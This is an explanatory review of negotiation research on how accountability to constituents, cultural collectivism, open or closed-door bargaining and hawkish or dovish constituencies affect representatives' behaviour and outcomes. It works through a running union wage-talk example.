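All three interactions between collectivism and accountability were statistically significant. A similar pattern in how favorably negotiators viewed each other fell just short of significance. Across all 51 pairs, accountability was associated with somewhat lower scores (r = -.26), though chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about one time in fifteen. An experimenter who ignored collectivism might have reported weak support for the usual view that accountability does harm.

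### What the reversal means

Gelfand and Realo had predicted the pattern for accountable pairs, but they explained the opposite pattern among unaccountable pairs only after seeing the results. They suggested that people who aren't being judged stop doing what others expect of them, and cited a 1988 study by Toshio Yamagishi in which Japanese participants competed in a social dilemma when nobody was monitoring them. His result makes it plausible that collectivists cooperate partly because others are watching, but it doesn't explain why individualists would become friendlier in private.

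"Less collectivist" is also a relative term, since many of the students it describes still agreed with the statements, but more mildly. The average score was 6.6 out of 9, and about two thirds of the pairs probably scored between 6.1 and 7.1. Asian American pairs averaged 7.0 and Caucasian pairs 6.4.

It is also unclear how the accountable collectivists earned more points. Gelfand and Realo measured cooperation by asking negotiators afterward how they had behaved, and across all the pairs these answers were almost uncorrelated with points (r = .07). The students may have overstated how cooperative they were, or some other difference between the pairs, such as persistence in looking for a trade, may have mattered more than cooperation.

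The most serious gap is that nobody asked the representatives what they thought their managers wanted. The norm-enforcement argument depends on that belief, which had to be inferred from collectivism and behavior. The experiment also can't separate a negotiator's own norms from her manager's, since the two had similar backgrounds and had just spent ten minutes together. Pairing a collectivist negotiator with an individualist manager could help distinguish them, because she should become more competitive if she is seeking approval but stay cooperative if she is following norms she absorbed growing up.

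### The same advertisement in Estonia

In the second study, 66 American and 43 Estonian students read about a similar negotiation and rated how cooperative, pleasant or calm they expected it to be. Highly accountable students read that they would have to justify the deal to a manager, whose evaluation would determine their salary. In this group, the more collectivist students expected a more cooperative negotiation, while among unaccountable students the more collectivist again expected a less cooperative one.

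This finding repeats the interaction with different people and a different method, so the first result is less likely to be a fluke. But these students never negotiated, and the descriptions they read differed in more than accountability. The unaccountable participants also read that they had "complete authority for making decisions" after many years with the company. Roloff and Campion had already found that authority can change how accountable people bargain.

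Gelfand and Realo chose Estonia because earlier research had found Estonians to be more collectivist than Americans. Their own Estonian and American students did not differ in collectivism, perhaps because Estonia had changed so much during the 1990s. The study therefore provides evidence about differences between individuals but little about differences between the two countries.

### When the other negotiator belongs to the group

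In both studies, people negotiated, or imagined negotiating, with someone of their own ethnicity or nationality. Gelfand and Realo suggested that accountable collectivists might compete against an outsider, since norms of harmony apply mainly within the group.

Liu, Friedman and Hong (2012), in *Culture and accountability in negotiation*, tested whether the effect of accountability depends on the other side's group membership. In two studies with Chinese and American participants, they compared high with low accountability and in-group with out-group counterparts. Accountability led to a more relationship-minded approach only among Chinese participants facing a member of their own group.

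This considerably narrows the norm-enforcement argument. A representative may value harmony and still have no reason to seek it with the other side. In the wage talks, the effect of Sunday's meeting could depend on whether the members see the manager as a neighbor who works at the same factory or as an outsider sent by the head office. Many of the conflicts where people most want cooperation are between groups that see each other as outsiders.

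The Chinese participants who adopted the friendlier approach had stronger fixed-pie perceptions and achieved lower joint gains. Gelfand and Realo, by contrast, had found that accountable collectivists earned more. Both papers found that accountability can make some negotiators friendlier, but their results differ on whether this helps.

### How a friendly negotiation can produce a worse deal

Suppose the union and management negotiators both want to avoid a quarrel. The union negotiator opens at 6% and ten days' notice, and the management negotiator at 2% and two days. She comes down to 5% and eight days, and he matches her concession by going up to 3% and four days. They then settle amicably at 4% and six days, which gives each side 60 points.

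Because they moved equally on both issues, neither learned which one mattered more to the other. If she had offered to give up notice but refused to move on pay, he would have had reason to suspect she cared more about pay. He might then have offered the trade that gives each side 80 points. A negotiator who thinks it is rude to refuse may therefore withhold useful information.

The trade can also look less friendly than the split, because one person has to ask for the whole 6%, which may seem greedy, and the other has to ask for two days' notice. Two considerate people who assume they have the same priorities may be too polite to make those requests, and so never learn that the assumption is wrong.

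This fits dual-concern theory's prediction for people who care about each other but don't resist yielding. But in the two-edged sword experiment, accountability helped people who expected to cooperate reach better deals. Constituents who value harmony may have a different effect, because they give a representative less reason to hold out. If so, accountability to them could lead her to lower her minimum from 70 points to 50.

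The effect of accountability may also depend on what people must answer for. Process accountability weakened fixed-pie perceptions in *Unfixing the fixed-pie*, and it might also weaken them in a negotiator who hates confrontation.

A lower joint outcome isn't always a mistake. The even split gives each side 20 fewer points than the trade, but the negotiators may recover those points if avoiding an argument this year makes next year's talks easier. An experiment that ends with one agreement cannot measure that benefit.

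### Teams in Taiwan and the United States

Teammates can also enforce norms, since they hear everything a negotiator says. Gelfand and colleagues reasoned that the presence of a teammate would therefore make Taiwanese negotiators more concerned with harmony, and so worse at finding good trades. They compared negotiations between two-person teams with negotiations between individuals. None of the negotiators had constituents, so the experiments bear only indirectly on representatives.

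In the first experiment, 84 American and 86 Taiwanese undergraduates played chefs and entrepreneurs setting up a catering business. Gelfand and colleagues scored each agreement by comparing the number of packages that would have been better for both sides with the number that would have been worse for both. A score of 1 means that no package was better for both. In the wage talks, the trade would score 1. The even split would score .50, because two packages are better for both sides and two are worse for both.

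| Average efficiency, first experiment | Solos | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | .90 | .64 |
| United States | .75 | .86 |

On average, the Taiwanese teams did worse than the Taiwanese solo negotiators, while the American teams and solos did not differ significantly. These averages leave out the talks that ended in deadlock, which were half of the Taiwanese talks and 7% of the American ones, so they include only 15 Taiwanese agreements. Gelfand and colleagues also used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. By the usual two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap that large between the Taiwanese teams and solos nearly one time in ten.

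The deadlocks are hard to reconcile with a theory that people are too eager for harmony. Gelfand and colleagues suspected that the Taiwanese students hesitated to accept a deal because they had no minimum to compare it with, so in a second experiment, with 144 Americans and 100 Taiwanese, they told everyone to accept no less than 100 points. Only one negotiation ended in deadlock, and the Taiwanese teams again reached less efficient agreements than the solos. Overall, efficiency averaged .91 in Taiwan and .98 in the United States. American teams again did no better than solos, unlike in some earlier research, but the solos had reached .97, which left the teams little room to do better.

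The second experiment also measured norms directly, which the 1999 studies had not. After the talks, participants rated how strongly most people in their country believed in the benefits of harmony. Taiwanese participants gave higher ratings, which statistically explained part of the Taiwanese teams' poor performance, but the range of plausible values for this indirect effect only just excluded zero. In theory, harmony ratings should be more strongly related to efficiency in teams than in solo negotiators, but the analysis found no significant difference. Because participants gave their ratings after the talks, a pleasant but unproductive negotiation might also have influenced their answers.

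Familiarity may also explain the difference between the two countries. Many of the Taiwanese participants knew one another, with an average closeness of 2.22 on a scale from 1 (extremely close) to 5 (not at all close). The Americans averaged 4.78, so most were nearly strangers. Adjusting for closeness did not change the results, but the adjustment can't reliably separate the effects of closeness and country when the two groups' ratings overlap so little. Research in the United States has also found that teams of friends settle too readily. Comparing Taiwanese classmates with American classmates would be fairer.

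The kind of conflict may also matter. In *Team Negotiation Across Cultures*, Gelfand, Brett and colleagues (2005) reported that Taiwanese teams did worse than solo negotiators when making a deal but better when settling a dispute. They also found that American teams did better than solo negotiators in deal-making, a result that neither of the 2013 experiments reproduced. A wage negotiation has features of both, since the two sides are making a new agreement but may also be arguing over an old grievance. If harmony norms hold a team back only in friendly deal-making, the effect is unlikely to appear in a bitter strike.

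### Students, countries and later tests

All the participants in the 1999 and 2013 papers were students, and the stakes were small. Gelfand and Realo noted that experts and novices often behave similarly in such tasks. That gives some reassurance that the students' lack of skill didn't distort the results, but less that experienced negotiators follow the same norms. A union officer with 20 years' experience has learned what the union's members approve of, and may rely very little on what people in the country generally approve of.

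National labels can also make people seem more alike than they are. The Asian Americans in the 1999 experiment had backgrounds in several parts of Asia and had chosen the same American university. Liu, Friedman and Hong compared countries, while Gelfand and Realo compared people by their scores, which could explain some of the disagreement about outcomes. A nationality or a score is at best a rough guide to what a representative thinks her constituents want. *Lacking pluralism?* (Schoen, 2020) critically reviews how negotiation researchers use such broad cultural dimensions.

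Imai and Gelfand (2010) observed that most research on culture compares negotiators who face someone from their own culture, and cited the 1999 paper as an example. Such research can't show what happens when an accountable negotiator who expects harmony meets one who expects a contest. If the second treats a generous offer from the first as weakness, the first could do worse than in any same-culture experiment.

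Interaction effects are hard to replicate, as Gelfand and Realo warned, and only eight of their accountable pairs were Asian American. The 2012 studies are close to a replication, but they supported the prediction about behavior only for in-group counterparts and contradicted the finding about outcomes. *How to dissolve fixed‐pie bias in negotiation?* (Liu, Liu and Zhang, 2016), a later simulation with 256 participants, also examined accountability and group membership. It focused mainly on how negotiators revise their mental models of the negotiation, so it does not directly repeat the 1999 experiment.

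A better test would measure what representatives believe before they negotiate and vary the people they answer to. An experimenter could assign collectivist and individualist representatives to managers of either kind, let each pair talk, and then ask the representatives how they thought their managers wanted them to bargain. Half the representatives would later have to justify the deal to their managers. If accountability moved representatives toward their managers' norms, constituents could change a representative's behavior by telling her what they value. If it moved representatives toward their own norms, constituents might do better to choose a different negotiator.

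## Open-door and closed-door bargaining since 2001

To decide whether to replace their negotiator, constituents have to work out what kind of negotiator she is, and often they can judge only by what she does in the talks. Political economists have used game theory to study how a representative would bargain if she knew her constituents were judging her this way. Blake attributed posturing, or taking a hard position to show loyalty, to the fear of looking like a traitor. In the newer models, a representative can posture even if she doesn't mind losing face, because she wants to keep her post and knows that her constituents will draw conclusions from the positions she takes.

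### Why a loyal negotiator would posture

The political scientist David Stasavage developed a model of this kind in *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004). Constituents see the positions their representative takes when the doors are open, but only the result when they are closed. In both cases, they don't know whether she is loyal, meaning that she wants what they want, or biased toward some other interest. A hard position in public can signal loyalty, so even a loyal representative may take one that makes deadlock more likely.

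In a simplified version of the wage talks, management will pay at most 4%. The union's negotiator knows this, but the members don't. They watch the talks on a live stream and think there is a 50% chance that she is loyal. A loyal negotiator values the 4% deal at 40 points, as the members do. A biased one values it at 120 because she hopes for a job with the company, and a strike would ruin her chances.

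The talks succeed nine times in ten if the negotiator takes a moderate position, but only six times in ten if she declares on camera that she will never go below 6%, because management sometimes walks out.

| Average value of the talks to the negotiator | Moderate position | Hard position | Cost of the hard position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Biased | 108 | 72 | 36 |

A negotiator's post is worth 30 points to her if the members are sure she is loyal, nothing if they are sure she is biased, and 15 if they think the odds are even. If both kinds of negotiator bargained moderately, the members would learn nothing and the post would be worth 15 to either.

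A loyal negotiator could then do better by taking the hard position. She would lose 12 points, but her post would be worth 15 points more because the members would be sure of her loyalty. They would realize that no biased negotiator would give up 36 points for a post worth at most 30. Once loyal negotiators behave this way, the members assume that any moderate negotiator is biased, and a loyal one who wants to be moderate stands to lose all 30 points.

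The hard position gains the members nothing, since management can give only 4%. The members' talks now fail 40% of the time with a loyal negotiator and 10% of the time with a biased one. None of the numbers represents shame or pride. The loyal negotiator postures because she loses less from a deadlock than a biased one would, and the members believe her for the same reason.

If negotiators valued the post more, at 90 points, a biased negotiator would also take the hard position, so the members would learn nothing by watching. She would give up 36 points, but the members would still think it equally likely that she was biased or unbiased, which would be worth 45 points to her. The talks would fail 40% of the time whoever represented the members.

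*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* reaches a similar conclusion about skill. In its model, constituents are unsure how well their representative can judge what the other side wants. When bargaining is open, less skilled representatives bargain more aggressively to improve their reputation. For example, a union negotiator who can't tell whether management would agree to a 5% raise might hold out for it to look like a colleague who can tell and holds out with confidence.

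Representatives in the laboratory used more contentious tactics when their constituents watched. Either model could explain this, but the representatives were students with no position to lose, so a dislike of losing face may explain it better.

### What closed doors can hide

If the members learned only whether there was a deal, a negotiator could not impress them with a speech about 6%. A loyal negotiator would be moderate, and the talks would succeed nine times in ten. Closed doors look better so far, but only because the biased negotiator in this example gets the members the same 4% as the loyal one.

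Behind closed doors she could settle for 3% and tell the members it was all management could pay. They might suspect her, but she cares more about the job with the company than about her post. With open doors, they would have seen management offer 4% and would vote the deal down. The table gives the members' average points, counting failed talks as zero:

| | Loyal negotiator | Biased negotiator | Average at even odds |
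|---|---|---|---|
| Open doors | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| Closed doors, biased negotiator settles for 3% | 36 | 18 | 27 |
| Closed doors, biased negotiator settles for 3.5% | 36 | 27 | 31.5 |

The members should therefore prefer open-door bargaining if a biased negotiator could give away a lot in private, and closed-door bargaining if she could give away only a little. Open-door bargaining also lets them see whom to replace next spring, a benefit the table doesn't include.

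Malis and Smith (2021) modeled a comparable exchange in diplomacy, in which a leader can make a concession to a foreign power in return for an official visit. When they bargain in secret, the leader's rival at home sees whether the visit happens but only sometimes learns how much the leader conceded. Secrecy makes such exchanges possible, and the foreign power always gains from them.

Countries in a dispute at the World Trade Organization first try to settle it in private. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that this lets them strike deals that disadvantage other countries. It also notes evidence that states settle more readily behind closed doors. The two points may be connected, since agreement is easier when those who would object are absent.

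In an experiment reported in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman found that people who had to compete for favors from those in power did so through private messages. When all communication was public, participants competed less and the outcomes were more equal. But the audience was the other bargainers, so participants had no constituents to impress by posturing.

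### Offers made to be refused

An audience can also give the other side a reason to prevent agreement. *The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty 2000, journal version 2001) models bargaining between the US Congress and the president in front of voters who don't know how extreme the president is. Congress writes a bill, and the president signs or vetoes it. The president wants to look moderate, but Congress wants the president to look extreme.

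Congress therefore sometimes writes a bill that it knows the president will veto, even though both would prefer a compromise to leaving the law unchanged. In the model, the two sides know each other's preferences, so the veto does not result from a misunderstanding.

Management could try this on the live stream. It might offer 6% if the union gives up the right to strike for ten years, knowing the negotiator has to refuse. Members who give union rules little thought would see her turn down the full pay claim. Some might vote to replace her, possibly with someone management would find easier to deal with.

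The talks fail even though these voters like moderation, which complicates the advice that constituents who want a settlement should say so. If management also hears them, it learns that it can damage their representative by making her look unreasonable.

Groseclose and McCarty tested one of the model's predictions, that a veto should lower the president's approval rating. Between 1956 and 1992, vetoing a major bill lowered a president's approval by about two percentage points, roughly twice the effect of a one-point drop in GDP. Congress therefore had something to gain from provoking vetoes. The test doesn't show how often Congress wrote a bill for that purpose, because approval could also fall after a veto over an honest disagreement.

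### Seeing decisions and seeing their consequences

Economists had good reason to expect openness to help, because Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that when employers can tie pay to what they observe, more information about the employee never does harm. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, studied people whose reward is their reputation, such as experts who want to keep their jobs. He distinguished between seeing what an expert decided and seeing how the decision turned out.

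Prat's experts are unbiased, but they differ in ability, don't know how able they are and want to look able. His numerical example can be applied to the wage talks. Half of all negotiators are able. Half the time management can afford 5%, and the negotiator should hold out for it. Otherwise it can afford only 4%, and she should settle. An able negotiator always recognizes when management can afford 5%, but when it can't, her impression is no better than a coin toss. Less able negotiators are guessing in both cases.

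Suppose every negotiator acts on her impression and the members later learn what management could afford. If they also know what she decided, they will estimate the chance that she is able as follows:

| | Management could afford 5% | Management could afford only 4% |
|---|---|---|
| **She held out** | 67% | 50% |
| **She settled** | 0% | 50% |

Holding out never makes a negotiator look worse than settling, and it may make her look better, so she will hold out even when she thinks management has reached its limit. All negotiators therefore hold out, which is the right choice half the time.

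If the members find out only whether her decision was right, not what it was, she can best impress them by being right. She therefore follows her impression and is right five times in eight. The members also learn more about her, because their estimate of the chance that she is able rises to 60% after a success and falls to 40% after a failure. They learn nothing from a decision that every negotiator makes.

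The negotiators in this example are tough only because they show their ability by recognizing when management can pay more. If they showed it by recognizing when management had reached its limit, they would all settle too early.

Members can gain from seeing their negotiator's decisions. If an able negotiator also recognized at least three quarters of the cases in which management had reached its limit, negotiators would act on their impressions even when members saw their decisions. Seeing those decisions would then help members judge a negotiator's ability more accurately.

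Prat concluded that people should not reveal a decision before its consequences are known, because only the fear of being wrong deters experts from copying what an able expert would probably do. He noted that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, lets citizens see the papers behind a public decision only after the government has carried it out. The drafters of the US Constitution met in secret, which one of them, George Mason, called "a proper precaution."

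Decisions and consequences are harder to keep separate in bargaining. When members see a deal at 4%, they learn at once that their negotiator settled, but they may need another year, and the company's accounts, to learn whether management could have paid 5%. The announcement cannot be delayed that long when members have to vote on the deal on Sunday.

Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, objected that letting constituents see consequences can also be harmful if some mistakes do more damage than others. Suppose a strike has a 60% chance of success. A negotiator who wants the members to see that she made the right call will call the strike, because it will probably succeed. But if success would gain each member $100 and failure would cost each $300, the strike would lose each member $60 on average.

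Prat's result is consistent with the evidence that process accountability helps negotiators find trades. The audience in his model sees only what an expert chose, whereas a negotiator who also expects questions about her reasons gains less by copying the popular choice.

### Ministers in public and at lunch

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate laws, is an obvious place to test these models. When Prat wrote, it met behind closed doors and did not publish minutes. Since the end of 2009, the EU's treaties have required it to meet in public when it debates and votes on draft laws.

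Stasavage compared his model with the dispute over whether to open the Council and with eighteenth-century disputes over publicity in national parliaments, and found support for his hypotheses in both. But the hypotheses are partly about who wants open doors and when, and a minister's preference for privacy is weaker evidence about deadlock than a count of failed talks would be. The trainee diplomats in Druckman's simulation were also giving an opinion when they said that light press coverage had made them more flexible.

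*Negotiating with your mouth full* argues that when formal meetings become public, ministers have an incentive to move their real discussions elsewhere, especially on sensitive issues that divide people at home. It examines this with data on informal breaks in Council negotiations from 1990 to 2019. The breaks indicate where ministers may be bargaining, but they do not measure how tough ministers are or whether they agree.

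If ministers do move their discussions somewhere private, comparing deadlocks before and after the Council opened its doors would reveal little about how an audience affects bargaining. Ministers could make tough speeches in public and still reach the same compromises over lunch. Constituents might even get the disadvantages of both open and closed bargaining, since they would see the posturing but not the concessions.

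Votes in the Council are also a poor measure of deadlock. A minister can vote against a law that will pass anyway to show voters at home that she resisted it. Proposals that fail in negotiation often never reach a final vote. A rise in recorded opposition could therefore mean more posturing, more real disagreement or just more laws that some countries dislike.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

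Much better evidence about publicity comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to prepare minutes, and members believed the tapes were erased afterward. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had kept 17 years of transcripts. According to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*, their existence surprised many of the Federal Reserve's other top officials.

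The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and decided to release new ones after five years. Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said once they expected the public to read them. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements."

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used records of FOMC meetings to test whether members who care about their careers become more reluctant to disagree when they expect their discussions to be published. They found that the decision to publish had changed members' incentives to dissent. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, describe the change as members becoming less likely to dissent from the chair.

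Hansen and colleagues analyzed what speakers said, using an algorithm that treats groups of words that tend to occur together as topics and estimates how much of each statement concerns each topic. After 1993, meetings became less interactive, more scripted and more concerned with numbers.

The economy also changed after 1993, which could have altered the discussions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared how new and experienced members changed. New members should respond more to publicity because outsiders know less about their ability. This comparison accounts for changes that affected everyone equally, but not for any that affected newcomers more.

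| Part of the meeting | How newer members changed, relative to experienced ones |
|---|---|
| Discussion of the economy, for which members prepare | Used more numbers and covered more topics |
| Discussion of what to do about interest rates, which is more spontaneous | Interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language |

Publicity seems to have made newer members prepare better and then disagree less. To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much other members took up the topics that a speaker had raised. By this measure, newer members gained influence, especially over Greenspan, so Hansen and colleagues concluded that the benefit from preparation was probably at least as important as the harm from conformity. But other members could have taken up a newer member's topics partly because they were safe, not only because they were informative.

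These results confirm that people change what they say when they expect a record to become public, even if publication is five years away, but the change was the opposite of posturing. The audience's effect depends on what a person wants to prove to it. A union negotiator can show loyalty by refusing to agree with management, while a new member of an expert committee may look foolish if she disagrees with the chair and turns out to be wrong. Hansen and colleagues note that in some models, experts who are confident of their own ability exaggerate their disagreements instead.

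The committee can decide by majority vote, so less dissent does not mean fewer deadlocks either. Counting only official votes would also miss most of the disagreement in Washington. Meade (2005) found that in the Greenspan years, members dissented in about 7.5% of official votes but voiced disagreement at a rate of about 30% when they discussed short-term interest rates. At the Bank of England, official dissent averaged 17% from mid-1998.

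More disagreement at the Fed may not change the decision much. The University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that the chair's preferred change in policy has passed almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have had only a weak effect. In wage talks, by contrast, either negotiator can prevent an agreement by refusing to sign.

### Legislators who reject compromise

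Legislators are more like union negotiators, since they bargain in public and voters can remove them. Before 1970, the US Congress did not record most of its votes and banned television and radio from committee hearings. By the end of the 1970s, it had opened all its committee hearings and votes to the public. King and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Legislators as Negotiators*, suggested that the most serious harm from this openness might be the loss of possible solutions, because legislators take a political risk when others see them compromise.

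In an experiment by Lee Sigelman and colleagues, voters said they wanted lawmakers to look after the long term, but in a simulated election they rewarded those who did what constituents wanted at the moment. If a union's members behaved the same way, a negotiator who believed their promise to judge her on long-term results could lose her post.

King and Zeckhauser also summarize three reasons that John Gilmour gave in 1995 for politicians' refusal to compromise:

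- They need to differ from their opponents at the next election.
- The voters who follow negotiations most closely are the most ideological and the least in favor of compromise.
- Accepting part of what they want now may cost them the chance to get all of it later.

Only the second clearly involves an audience that punishes concessions. The third could apply behind closed doors. If a 4% raise makes members less angry about their pay, the union may find it harder to win 6% next year, so a loyal negotiator might refuse 4% even if nobody were watching.

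The number of bills that fail is a poor measure of posturing. King and Zeckhauser report that only about 7% of bills in the House of Representatives become law, but legislators introduce many of the others for purely political purposes, without expecting to negotiate over them. To count deadlocks, a researcher would have to identify bills that the two sides really bargained over and for which some compromise would have left both better off.

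Elections also push legislators toward agreement, because unfinished bills expire and voters pay attention to recent successes. King and Zeckhauser observe that bargains become much more likely in the final days. Mosterd and Rutte's accountable representatives, by contrast, deadlocked more often under time pressure. Perhaps legislators settle because they know voters want results before an election, whereas the representatives in the experiment had no reason to think a modest deal would please anyone.

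## Representatives of divided constituencies, 2009 to 2022

Voters who all want results before an election may still disagree about whether to compromise, and so may union members. Benton and Druckman's representatives in 1974 had at most one message to interpret. Suppose instead that four shop stewards talk to the union's negotiator before Thursday, and three tell her to settle while the fourth tells her to fight. She could follow the majority, aim for something in between, or try to satisfy whichever steward is most likely to make trouble on Sunday. Although each steward's instruction is clear, together they leave her without a clear order because she doesn't know whose opinion will prevail when the members see the deal.

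Researchers call constituents who urge competitive bargaining hawks, and those who urge conciliation doves.

### One hawk among three doves

Steinel, De Dreu and colleagues (2007) examined mixed messages of this kind in a working paper that became the article *When constituencies speak in multiple tongues* (2009). Participants acted as sellers for a group. According to a Dutch review of this research, *Oorsprong en gevolgen van parochiale en universele coöperatie in intergroepsconflicten* (Aaldering, van Kleef and de Dreu, 2016), the negotiation was over the price of a holiday, and the experimenters invented the constituents' messages. Some sellers heard only from hawks or only from doves. Others got three messages of one kind and one of the other, or equal numbers of both. The sellers did not bargain with a live opponent, so the experiments measured only their willingness to concede.

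Sellers with one hawk among three doves conceded clearly less than sellers with only doves, but sellers with one dove among three hawks did not concede clearly more than sellers with only hawks. In a third experiment, with 87 participants, hawks had more influence even when the two factions were the same size. The working paper reports that representatives followed the majority unless a hawkish minority objected. The published article goes further, reporting that they became more conciliatory only when every constituent asked for it.

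A hawkish minority's influence on representatives apparently doesn't depend on its power to veto a deal. If the group has to approve a deal unanimously, a single hawk can block it, so the representative has a good reason to please him. If a majority is enough, three doves can pass the deal over his objection. In their second experiment, Steinel and colleagues told their 132 participants that the group would use one rule or the other, and the hawkish minority was influential under both. However, with so many participants divided among several mixtures of hawks and doves and two rules, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the rules.

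The representatives' own values did not matter much either. Pro-social representatives gave in to the hawkish minority as readily as selfish ones. *Interest (mis)alignments in representative negotiations* (Aaldering, Greer and colleagues, 2013) offers a likely reason. In that study, pro-social representatives were more willing than selfish ones to sacrifice their own interests, but they sacrificed most when only their constituents would benefit, and somewhat less when the other side would benefit too. Pro-social negotiators may therefore be kind mainly to the people they represent. A temporary frame of mind may have more effect than a lasting trait, since *Negotiating as a Group Representative* reports that hawks have less influence when experimenters first prime representatives to be pro-social.

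### Why hawkish voices weigh more

Steinel and his colleagues concluded that representatives give hawkish messages more weight than dovish ones. They suggested that hawks seem more loyal because they appear to be protecting the group, whereas doves are asking it to risk being exploited.

But one hawk could also be enough if the representative gave every message the same weight. In the earlier example of the traitor trap, the union negotiator was safer holding out whenever she saw more than a 23% chance that the members wanted a fight. Suppose she treats the four stewards as a fair sample of the members:

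| Messages from four stewards | Estimated chance that the members want a fight | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Four doves | 0% | Settle |
| Three doves, one hawk | 25% | Hold out |
| Two of each | 50% | Hold out |
| One dove, three hawks | 75% | Hold out |
| Four hawks | 100% | Hold out |

This reproduces the published result, in which representatives softened only when all their constituents were doves. The representative heeds the hawk because she has more to lose by ignoring him than by ignoring the doves, not because she finds him more persuasive or more loyal.

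A researcher could separate these explanations by telling some representatives that their constituents would blame them equally for either mistake. Representatives who only wanted to avoid the worse mistake would then hold out only if they thought their constituents probably wanted a fight, so one hawk in four should no longer sway them. If one hawk still did, that would support the idea that representatives give hawkish messages extra weight.

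Representatives may also start out expecting their constituents to want toughness, as Benton and Druckman's representatives seemed to do when they heard nothing from them. A dove then has to change their minds, whereas one hawk only confirms what they already expected. The hawk's advice may also be good in a sale where price is the only issue, because a seller who concedes less gets more as long as the buyer stays.

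### The status of the minority

A hawk's advice is less obviously good in an integrative negotiation, where refusing to concede can prevent a trade that would benefit both sides. *Why hawks fly higher than doves* (Aaldering and De Dreu, 2012) used an integrative task in which representatives of a union and a company negotiated a collective contract. Three constituents took one view and the fourth took the other. Aaldering and De Dreu also varied the dissenter's status by giving representatives false scores on "visuality", a made-up personality trait supposedly related to status and success.

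Representatives found better trades when the majority was dovish and the lone hawk had low status. When the hawk had high status, they did no better than representatives whose majority was hawkish. Agreements under a hawkish majority, however, were about equally poor whether the lone dove had high or low status.

Representatives with a dovish majority and a low-status hawk also thought their constituents the most cooperative, and were the most confident that they would approve the deal. So status seems to have changed how representatives expected their constituents to judge the deal, which fits the approval reading. The union negotiator may assume that others will come to agree with a steward calling for a fight if he is a respected veteran, and that they won't if he joined last month. The experiment had no unanimous constituencies, so it can't show whether a low-status hawk still did some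 harm.

Constituents can also make their wishes clearer by reacting to an early offer. *Parochial and universal cooperation in intergroup conflicts* (2014), Aaldering's dissertation, reports that representatives cooperated more after constituents showed emotional approval of a cooperative first offer. According to the 2016 review, pro-social representatives responded to their constituents' emotions, but selfish ones did not. After dividing some points generously, pro-social representatives who learned that their constituents were happy went on to treat the two groups alike, while those who learned that their constituents were angry became generous mainly to their own group.

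### When both sides have the same kind of constituents

If a lone hawk can prevent good trades, constituents might do best if they are all dovish. *How representatives with a dovish constituency reach higher individual and joint outcomes* (Aaldering and Ten Velden, 2018) compared representatives who received four hawkish messages with representatives who received four dovish ones. Both negotiators in a pair received the same kind of message.

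Representatives of hawks demanded more at the start than representatives of doves but ended with less, both individually and jointly. In the online chats, representatives of doves evidently did more than give in. They exchanged more information, made more and better attempts to trade concessions across issues, threatened less and deadlocked less often, which helps explain their better results.

*Dovish and Hawkish Influence in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* (Aaldering and Kopelman, 2022) repeated this comparison and added a distributive task. In the first experiment, 93 pairs of participants, mostly students, each negotiated twice over a contract that covered salary, starting date, duration, later raises and health insurance. Each participant saw ten possible messages, with the three that the constituents had chosen marked in red. Those three were either all hawkish or all dovish.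 A participant could win €30 if the constituents approved the agreement.

In the integrative task, splitting every issue gave each side 645 points, and the best set of trades gave each side 810. Thirteen hawkish pairs and four dovish pairs deadlocked. The printed statistics imply totals of 46 and 47 pairs, so the deadlock rates were about 28% and 9%. In the distributive task, the rates were 37% and 21%, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in ten.

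Representatives of doves averaged 673 points in the integrative task, and representatives of hawks averaged 634. The difference comes almost entirely from deadlocks, which were scored as 495 points per person, half of the lowest joint outcome that any pair had agreed on. Without the deadlocks, both groups averaged about 689, so representatives of doves reached agreement more often but did not reach better agreements. The typical agreement captured only about a quarter of the possible gain over an even split. The 2018 result was stronger, because pairs representing doves also reached better agreements.

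Aaldering and Kopelman told half of the pairs in advance that they would negotiate with each other again. This did not change the outcomes in this experiment or their second one. In Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's two-edged sword experiment, expecting to work together later had reversed the effect of accountability. But Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's participants expected to cooperate, while Aaldering and Kopelman's expected another negotiation, which they might have seen as a second chance to exploit the same opponent.

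### Doves against hawks

Aaldering and Kopelman's second experiment addressed a question raised in the 2016 review, whether a dovish approach would still work if the other side listened to its hawks. It used 110 pairs, each with one representative of hawks and one of doves. The participants did not know that the other side's constituents had sent different messages.

The representatives of doves did worse, averaging 507 points against their opponents' 651 in the distributive task and 576 against 764 in the integrative task. The reported test for the integrative task falls just short of significance, which is odd because a difference this large should have given a much clearer result with this many pairs. The discrepancy may arise because the analysis adjusted for task order and the negotiators' roles.

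Together, the two experiments show what each kind of constituency could expect in the integrative task. The comparison is rough because the experiments had different participants, but their procedures were nearly the same.

| Average points for a representative | Opponent represents hawks | Opponent represents doves |
|---|---|---|
| **Represents hawks** | 634 | 764 |
| **Represents doves** | 576 | 673 |

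These averages form a prisoner's dilemma. Hawks get more than doves whatever the other side's constituents are like, but each side gets less when both are hawks than when both are doves. Constituents who care only about this year's deal could therefore have good reason to demand toughness, and both sides would end up worse off.

The dilemma depends on the 495 points that each negotiator got for deadlock. If deadlock were worth nothing, hawks facing hawks would average about 494 points and doves facing hawks about 513. The scores would then form a game of chicken, though the gap is too small to mean much. Zero may be a more realistic value for deadlock when union members would lose wages in a strike.

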